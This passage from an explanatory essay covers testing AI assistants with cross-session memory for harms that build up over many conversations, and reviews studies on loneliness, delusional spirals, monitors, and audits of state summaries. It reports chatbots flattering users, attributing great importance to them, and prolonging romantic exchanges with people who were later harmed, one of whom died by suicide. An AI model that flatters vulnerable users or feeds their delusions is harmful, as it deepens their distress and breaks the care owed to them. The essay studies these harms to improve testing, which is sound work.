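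The reduction in loneliness was also larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it didn't depend on how much time they spent on AI each day. The length of past use may therefore matter, but the researchers couldn't assign it at random, and early adopters may differ from other users.

The trial has other weaknesses. About 26% of the control group and 14% of the two-week group didn't complete the final survey, and 19% of the people in the two-week group who completed it had broken the ban. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, which may have influenced their answers. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which probably kept out the most dependent users. The trial also measured the effect of stopping, which may not be the opposite of the effect of starting.

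Evidence from heavier use is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants who used it more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjusting for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to chat, and those who became lonelier during the study may have chatted more as a result. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

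The same problem arises over a year of use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform of chatbot characters, and 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. At the second survey, people who engaged more with chatbots had lower wellbeing. The researchers attribute this mainly to users spending less time with others in person. But the survey measured all three at once, so people may instead have turned to chatbots because they had less company. The 63% who didn't take the second survey may also have fared differently.

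*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. But a trial of that size has a margin of error of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

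### Chat logs from people who came to harm

Trials last a few weeks and researchers watch over the participants, so evidence about the worst outcomes comes from chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations between chatbots and 19 people who said, or whose families said, that their chatbot use was psychologically harmful. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

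The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model label the logs. Users expressed delusional beliefs in 15.5% of their messages. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. A single compliment like this would probably pass a safety test, but some of these users exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so a tester who read them one at a time would often see only a small part of a user's history with the chatbot.

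These logs can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions. The participants came forward because they had been harmed, and there are no logs from similar users who weren't harmed, so the same flattery may be just as common in harmless chats. A chatbot could have started a delusion, strengthened one that already existed, or attracted someone who was becoming ill. Also, most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model.

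*DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer models by giving them the earlier part of real conversations like these. It uses 677 histories from 18 users, and finds that current chatbots still show behaviours associated with delusional spirals. This tests a long course of use better than a single message does, but the users were replying to another model, and no user reads the new replies. The test can find bad replies late in a spiral, but it can't show whether the user would have reached that point with a different assistant.

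### Adding a monitor to the state

Testers can check some whole-course requirements by adding information to the state. Researchers in reinforcement learning have the same problem when a reward depends on the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for serving food only if it has washed its hands and done nothing since to dirty them. If the robot's state records only the food, the reward seems arbitrary. Adding a yes-or-no entry for clean hands makes the reward predictable.

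A *reward machine* is a general version of that entry. It has a finite set of values, a starting value, a rule for changing the value after each event, and a rule for giving rewards. *Reward Machines* (2020) points out that a reward may depend on the history if we consider the environment alone, but only on the present if we consider the environment and the machine together. Engineers who verify software similarly use a small automaton to follow the program as it runs.

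For an assistant, the tester can write a *monitor* that reads each exchange, keeps a count or flag, and reports a breach when the requirement fails. Let s be the state summary, u the monitor's value and x the user's messages in the next session. Let o be what the monitor notices in the session, such as a sign of distress, and let δ(u, o) be its next value. The pair (s, u) then changes with probability

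P(s′, u′ | s, u, x) = Σ P(s′, o | s, x),

where the sum runs over every o for which δ(u, o) = u′. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) defines the same kind of combination, called a product, for decision processes and reward machines. The update condition now has to cover s′ and o together, because a session's effect on the memory store may be linked to what the monitor notices in it. If it does, and if the chance of a breach in a session depends only on (s, u) and x, the induction proof works as before, with breaches of the whole-course rule in place of single bad replies.

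### A rule that needs a timer

Suppose that for 14 days after a user shows a sign of distress, the assistant must not answer a question about dangerous doses of a medicine without offering support. The monitor for this rule is a timer that is set to 14 whenever the user shows a sign of distress, then falls by one each day until it reaches 0.

| Day | What happens | Timer | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
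| 1 | The user says she can't go on | 14 | Yes |
| 6 | She asks about a dose | 9 | Yes |
| 10 | She shows distress again | 14 | Yes |
| 20 | She asks about a dose | 4 | Yes |
| 24 | She asks about a dose | 0 | No |

The timer has 15 values, from 0 to 14. Combined with the 6,561 profiles in the earlier example, it gives 6,561 × 15 = 98,415 states. If the product doesn't show the timer to the model, the timer can't affect the model's replies. The tester can then reuse the same 3,280,500 replies instead of collecting 15 times as many, and check the ones about doses against the rule.

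That also reveals a problem with the product. Two users may have the same profile even though one had a crisis 10 days ago and the other three months ago. An assistant that can't tell them apart can obey the rule only by offering support to both. To do better, it needs the date of the last sign of distress, which something like OpenAI's cross-conversation safety summaries could supply. Some of the 98,415 states also combine a recent sign of distress with a profile that lists the user's mood as steady. These states arise when the memory writer missed the sign, and they are probably the most worth testing.

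Other rules need larger monitors. A rule might forbid the assistant to reassure a user about the same worry on more than three of any seven days. With one session a day, the monitor must record whether the assistant did so on each of the previous six days, which takes 2⁶ = 64 values. If the limit applies to each week from Monday to Sunday instead, five values are enough (zero, one, two, three, or more than three). But this simpler rule allows reassurance on six days in a row, from Friday to the following Wednesday. For escalation, the tester could list five pieces of information that are dangerous only in combination and record which of them the assistant has already given, which takes 2⁵ = 32 values.

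*Reward Machines* notes that a monitor with a fixed number of values cannot count without limit. Like the earlier example of complaints and thanks, some rules need an unlimited count, such as a rule that the assistant should never have reassured a user more often than it has suggested a doctor. The tester can still check such rules on histories of a fixed length.

### Staying safe needs a different state

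Control engineers have shown that a state sufficient for one goal may not be sufficient for another. Hauskrecht's doctor could act on the current probability of each disease because the goal was to maximize total reward. Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, consider a controller that must keep a system within safe limits at every step, such as a room between 17.5 and 22 degrees with an unreliable thermometer. The probabilities of the possible current temperatures are not enough for this goal.

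Suppose the controller thinks the room is equally likely to be cool or warm, and both temperatures are within the limits. In one case, the room could be warm now only if it went above 22 degrees earlier. If it is warm, the controller has already failed, so it should choose the heater setting that suits a cool room. In another case, the room has certainly stayed within the limits, so the controller should give both possibilities equal weight. The best action differs between the two cases even though the probabilities for the current temperature are the same.

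Lesser and Oishi combine the probability of each current state with the probability that the system was safe at every earlier step. They show that this gives the same result as an earlier method, which adds a yes-or-no flag to the state for whether the system has been safe so far. A tester can add the same flag to predict whether a user will meet at least one failure, which can't always be calculated from the failure probabilities of separate sessions.

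The result also applies to the user's condition, which the tester can see only through messages, much as the controller gets the temperature only from a poor thermometer. Lesser and Oishi warn that a controller that wrongly treats the state as known exactly may overestimate the chance of staying safe. A tester who treats a profile entry such as "steady mood" as a fact could make the same mistake. Tracking the probabilities properly is difficult, and the exact calculation soon becomes complicated even for a single heated room.

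### Harms that nobody can write a monitor for

The timer works only if something can recognise a sign of distress, and Moore and colleagues' labels show how hard that is. Even after three rounds of refining the definitions, human raters agreed only moderately to substantially, and the language model matched the human majority on 77.9% of a sample. Human reviewers confirmed 82 of the 133 messages that the model labelled as violent thoughts. One difficulty was telling role-play from sincere statements.

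The effects of an error also last longer in a monitor than in a test of single replies. Suppose a monitor wrongly finds distress in 1% of ordinary sessions, and a user has one session a day. The timer will then be running by mistake about 13% of the time, because each false alarm keeps it running for 14 days. A missed sign of distress can leave the user without the rule's protection for two weeks.

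The rarer a condition is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week in December 2025, found markers of severe user vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. If a monitor caught 90% of these conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, only about 6% of the conversations it flagged would have these markers.

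For other harms, people disagree about what the monitor should count. Daily use of an assistant may be dependence in one person and a sensible aid for another with a disability. Ten evenings of reassurance might comfort someone waiting for a test result but make matters worse for someone with an obsessive fear of illness. A tester can set the monitor's limit at ten evenings, but that number would be arbitrary unless clinicians had a reason to choose it, and it might need to differ between users.

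The loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured is even harder to detect, because the harm doesn't show up in the conversations. The chats contain requests for recipes and help with work, but not the phone call that the user didn't make. The researchers found the effect only by asking people how lonely they felt and comparing two randomly assigned groups. They could estimate the average effect, but not which participants would have been less lonely without ChatGPT. A monitor that reads one user's conversations has no comparison group, so testers can detect this kind of harm only with trials on groups of people.

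## How can testers check that a state summary leaves out nothing that matters?

The 14-day timer fills a gap that the tester already knew about, but a state summary can also leave out facts that nobody thought to include. A profile's failure rate won't reveal these omissions, just as the 11% average in the blood-thinner example hid one group at 2% and another at 20%. To find them, the tester has to take full histories that share the same summary and check whether the assistant treats them alike.

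### Comparing two histories with the same summary

The basic test has four steps.

1. Choose two different histories that have the same state summary.
2. Run each history through the product's own memory system and freeze the result, including any old chats that the assistant can search.
3. Send the same probes many times to both.
4. Check whether the two failure rates differ by more than two batches of replies from a single history would.

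The last step is necessary because replies vary by chance. Xu and colleagues allowed for this in RoutePrism by subtracting the disagreement between repeated answers to the same prompt. For replies that simply pass or fail, with failure rates p and q, the subtraction gives

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

The first bracket is the chance that replies from different histories disagree, and the second is the average chance that two replies from the same history disagree. If the two histories have failure rates of 2% and 20%, the result is 21.2% − 18.0% = 3.2 points, which is easy to overlook. Comparing the failure rates directly gives an 18-point difference.

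The person or program that judges the replies must also know each user's full history. Suppose two users have identical memory stores, and the assistant recommends ibuprofen to both. If one of them takes a blood thinner that the memory writer failed to record, only the reply to that user is a failure.

Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*, built pairs like this from artificial device logs. They took a log that a program had cut short, changed an event in the missing part, and cut the new log the same way. If the visible text was identical but the correct answer was different, the text was not enough to determine the answer. Qwen3-32B still gave the answer that was right for the original log in 87 of 203 such cases, and identified the answer as undetermined in only 7. A correct reply is therefore weak evidence that the summary contains what the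 model needed.

The update condition requires a second comparison. The tester turns on the memory writer, runs the same session many times from each history, and compares how often each new summary appears.

### How many replies the test needs

Let n be the number of replies needed from each history to tell failure rates p and q apart. The usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

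The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning the test wrongly reports a difference in 5% of cases where the rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference of the given size.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Replies from each history |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | about 235,000 |

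Testers need only about 45 replies from each blood-thinner group to tell their failure rates of 2% and 20% apart. But for failures as rare as one in 10,000, they need 470,000 replies to compare a single pair of histories on a single probe. Testing one pair for each of the 6,561 profiles would take about 3.1 billion replies, so testers can't compare rare failures directly.

Finding no difference doesn't show that the histories are equivalent either, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Showing that two rates of 1% are within half a percentage point of each other takes about 6,800 replies from each history, at the same significance level and power.

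### Substitutes for counting rare failures

A tester can instead have a judge score each reply, for example from 0 to 100 for how risky the advice is. Every reply then adds information, not just the rare failures. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 250 replies from each history. But the average score can change without any change in the rare failures, and vice versa.

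Judges also make mistakes. Kim and Koch (2026) found in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?* that a model's average score on questions about past conversations fell from 48.9 to 43.4 when it received three passages instead of ten. The judge scoring the answers saw neither the question nor the conversation. It once gave zero to the answer "No information available", although the marking guide called for exactly that. The researchers calculated that, in the worst case, errors in 22 of the 1,084 pairs of scores could account for the whole difference.

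Testers can also substitute requests near the refusal boundary, which the assistant refuses about half the time. Suppose a fact missing from the summary doubles the odds of a failure. If a request fails 0.01% of the time, the rate rises to about 0.02%, and detecting that increase takes 235,000 replies per history. If a request fails 50% of the time, the rate rises to 67%, and detecting that takes about 130. The method is weak because it assumes the missing fact affects both requests equally. For example, the fact that a user takes a blood thinner matters for a question about painkillers but probably has no effect on a borderline question about picking locks.

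Some developer interfaces also give the probability of each possible next word. If the probability of "ibuprofen" at a certain point in a reply is 0.01% after one history and 0.02% after the other, the tester can see the difference without sampling thousands of replies. But the same bad advice can be worded in many ways, and a model that reasons before answering may reach it by many routes. Other interfaces may show only the most likely words, or no probabilities at all. Since almost any change in the text shifts the probabilities slightly, the tester still has to decide how large a shift matters.

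### Finding the missing fact and adding it

When two histories with the same summary have different failure rates, the tester needs to find out why. Software engineers do something similar with *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced in a 2000 paper of the same name. An *abstraction* is a simplified model of a program that merges many of its states.

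1. Start with a coarse abstraction that allows everything the program can do, and perhaps more.
2. Search the abstraction for a path to an error. If there is none, the program is free of that error.
3. If there is one, check whether the real program can follow the same path. If it can, the error is real.
4. If it can't, the path exists only because the abstraction merged states that behave differently. Split them and return to step 2.

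The conference version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), reports a test on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, each storing one bit. The design could have up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, far more than the number of 30-session histories counted earlier for any assistant.

For an assistant, a counterexample is a pair of histories that have the same summary but lead to different results. In the blood-thinner example, the pair could be the histories of one user from the found group and one from the missed group. The second user's history may contain 200 remarks that could explain the difference. The tester can add half of them to the text the model receives, check whether the failure rate falls, and keep splitting whichever half lowers it. This takes about eight rounds if a single remark is responsible, but it can miss remarks that matter only in combination.

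The tester then adds only the suspected remark back to the summary, as Xu and colleagues did with single records. If mentioning the blood thinner lowers the failure rate from 20% to 2%, and an unrelated remark of the same length leaves it at 20%, the tester has found the missing fact.

The next step is to find where the product lost the fact. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks in turn whether the store contains the fact, whether the stored version keeps the critical details, whether the search returns it and whether the model uses it. For example, a memory writer might shorten "deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts", which would pass the first check and fail the second.

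The answer determines what to add to the summary. In the blood-thinner example, both users mentioned the medicine, but the search usually misses one of the remarks. A field that records only "takes a blood thinner" would be the same for both users. The new field needs three values: no blood thinner mentioned, mentioned where the search usually finds it, and mentioned where the search usually misses it.

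Adding that field triples the number of profiles from 6,561 to 19,683, and the number of replies in the full test from 3,280,500 to 9,841,500. Adding four such fields in total would bring the test to 531,441 profiles and about 266 million replies.

Splitting only some profiles leaves fewer to test. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) illustrates refinement by splitting one state of a model into two. If the tester adds the new field only to the 2,187 profiles that list a daily medicine, the total is 10,935 profiles. But this would miss a user whose health field is blank because the memory writer failed to record the remark about the blood thinner, and she may be at greatest risk.

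Chance differences can also lead testers to add unnecessary detail to the state. If a tester compares 1,000 pairs of equivalent histories at the 5% level, about 50 will appear to differ. Repeating the test on those 50 with fresh replies should leave two or three that still appear to differ.

Refinement gives software engineers a kind of proof that is unavailable to testers of assistants. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extends the method to systems that behave partly by chance. Like the original method, it uses abstractions that approximate the system conservatively, so they may raise false alarms but don't hide real errors. A profile's average failure rate is not conservative, because an average of 11% can hide users whose rate is 20%. Recording the highest rate found among a profile's histories would be closer to the engineers'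 method, but an untested history could still have a higher rate.

### What researchers have tried

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares different histories with the same state summary to check whether the summary captures everything relevant to a conversational assistant's safety. Jain and colleagues came close, but they compared transcripts with profiles of the same history. The most similar work on method is about agents that carry out tasks.

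Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how far a summary changes an agent's next action. At each decision they sampled 24 actions with the full history and 24 with each of three shortened versions. Even samples from identical contexts would differ by chance. If an agent chose between two actions with equal probability, each action's share would differ by about 11 percentage points on average between two samples of 24. The researchers therefore corrected for this noise and measured the remaining difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

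| What the agent received | Difference from the full history |
|---|---|
| An older summary, plus recent events word for word | 0.149 |
| An updated summary that includes the recent events | 0.233 |
| The older summary, without the recent events | 0.289 |

Summarising the recent events did more than half as much damage as leaving them out. The researchers also restored the same situation and let the agent take up to five more actions with and without the new summary. The summary immediately caused more blocked actions, but it increased repeated work more at the second action than at the first. A tester who sends only one message to each history could miss such delayed effects.

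*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) automates a loop much like refinement. A language model writes a program that maintains a short state for an agent. If the agent does worse with the short state than with the full history, a model compares the two sets of runs, identifies what the state lacked, and revises the program, up to three times. The first program was good enough in 2 of 10 task families. Across three evaluations of the final programs, agents succeeded in 81.9% of tasks with the short states and 80.2% with full histories, a difference that could be due to chance.

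The search accepts a state if the agent's success rate with it is at least 90% of its success rate with the full history, which is too loose for safety testing. If an assistant gives safe replies 99% of the time with the full history, the same rule would accept a summary that lowers this to 89.1%, raising the failure rate from 1% to 10.9%. The rule also accepts any improvement, so a summary that makes an assistant look safer than it is could pass and mislead a tester.

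The full-history runs also need repeating because their results can vary widely. In the study, the agent with the full history succeeded 42%, 92% and 58% of the time in three evaluations on one family of 12 tasks. A single run could have made the same short state look much better or much worse than the full history.

*From Lossy to Verified* (2026) tests recall rather than safety. It answers each question once from summaries alone and once after searching the original records. A model then judges whether the summaries contained enough to answer without guessing.

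### Keeping some full histories as an audit

Refinement can find a missing fact only if two of the chosen histories differ on that fact and a probe depends on it. Testers should therefore keep running some full histories as an audit and compare the failures with those predicted from the summaries.

Suppose the summaries predict a failure rate of 1%. If the true rate is 2%, an audit of about 1,000 sessions has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the error may affect only a few users. If the failure rate is 20% for one user in 50 and 1% for the rest, the overall rate is 1.38%, and detecting the difference takes about 6,000 sessions. If the tester could choose histories so that a quarter came from the affected group, about 100 sessions would be enough.

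An audit therefore needs a random sample, which gives an unbiased check on the overall rate, and a selected sample of histories that are likely to break the summary. Tests of memory systems suggest where to look for the second kind:

- **Answers that refer to something the assistant said.** Kim and Koch tested a rule that kept all of the user's messages but only the last few of the assistant's. It helped Qwen2.5-14B when users stated their choices directly, but the model did worse when they accepted an earlier offer that the rule had dropped. A user who replies "yes, the second one" to a list of medicines creates the same problem.
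- **Conditions and degrees.** A memory writer can keep an allergy and lose its severity, or keep a habit and lose the condition attached to it.
- **Prohibitions.** As Salle and colleagues found, summaries drop these far more often than descriptions of what to build.
- **Other languages.** Chen found that rule violations after compaction rose by 42 points in Chinese and 22 in Spanish.

Testers can also search automatically for histories whose summaries lost information. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summariser by hiding parts of a history and checking how well a model can rebuild them from the summary and the remaining text. A tester could use the same check to rank histories by how much their summaries lost, although it would treat leaving out a holiday as about as serious as leaving out a medicine.

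Testers may miss differences that matter if they leave out a pair of histories because the wording is similar. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Bisimulation for GUI Agent Memory*, study agents that operate web pages, where two nearly identical tabs can respond differently to the same click. Their agent merges two pages in memory only if the same actions have led to matching results. Similarly, two chats may differ only in whether the user said she had or had not stopped her medicine.

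### Why an update voids the earlier checks

A successful check applies only to the combination of model, memory writer and retrieval settings that the tester used. Two histories that were equivalent for one model may not be for another, because the new model may respond to a fact that the old one ignored. Chittepu and colleagues warn that a state designed for one model may therefore omit information that another uses, especially if the second model is weaker and needs facts spelled out. When they gave Qwen-3.5-397B the states designed for GPT-5.6 Luna, average success was about the same as with full histories, but in one family of 19 tasks success fell from 95% to 84%. They recommend repeating the search for each new model.

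A new memory writer changes which histories share a summary, so histories paired under the old writer may no longer share one. Writers also lose different kinds of information. Garg and colleagues found that one memory system, StructMem, was good at keeping causal links but bad at retrieving several compatible facts, while Mem0 showed the opposite pattern.

Changing the settings can change the results even when the models stay the same. In Chen's tests of four ways to shorten a conversation, agents broke their rules in 38% of runs when the system kept only recent text, and in none when it also kept the oldest turn. In the blood-thinner example, retrieving more memories per question might move users from the missed group to the found group, but the tester would have to measure the new rates to find out.

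After an update, the tester can reuse the histories, probes and fields but not the results. It makes sense to first retest the pairs that disagreed before, since they are the quickest to show a change, and then repeat the random audit.

Outside testers may not know when an update has happened. They can look for changes in the model by sending a fixed set of probes every week to an account without memory. To look for changes in the memory writer, they can replay the same short conversations into new accounts and compare what the assistant saves.
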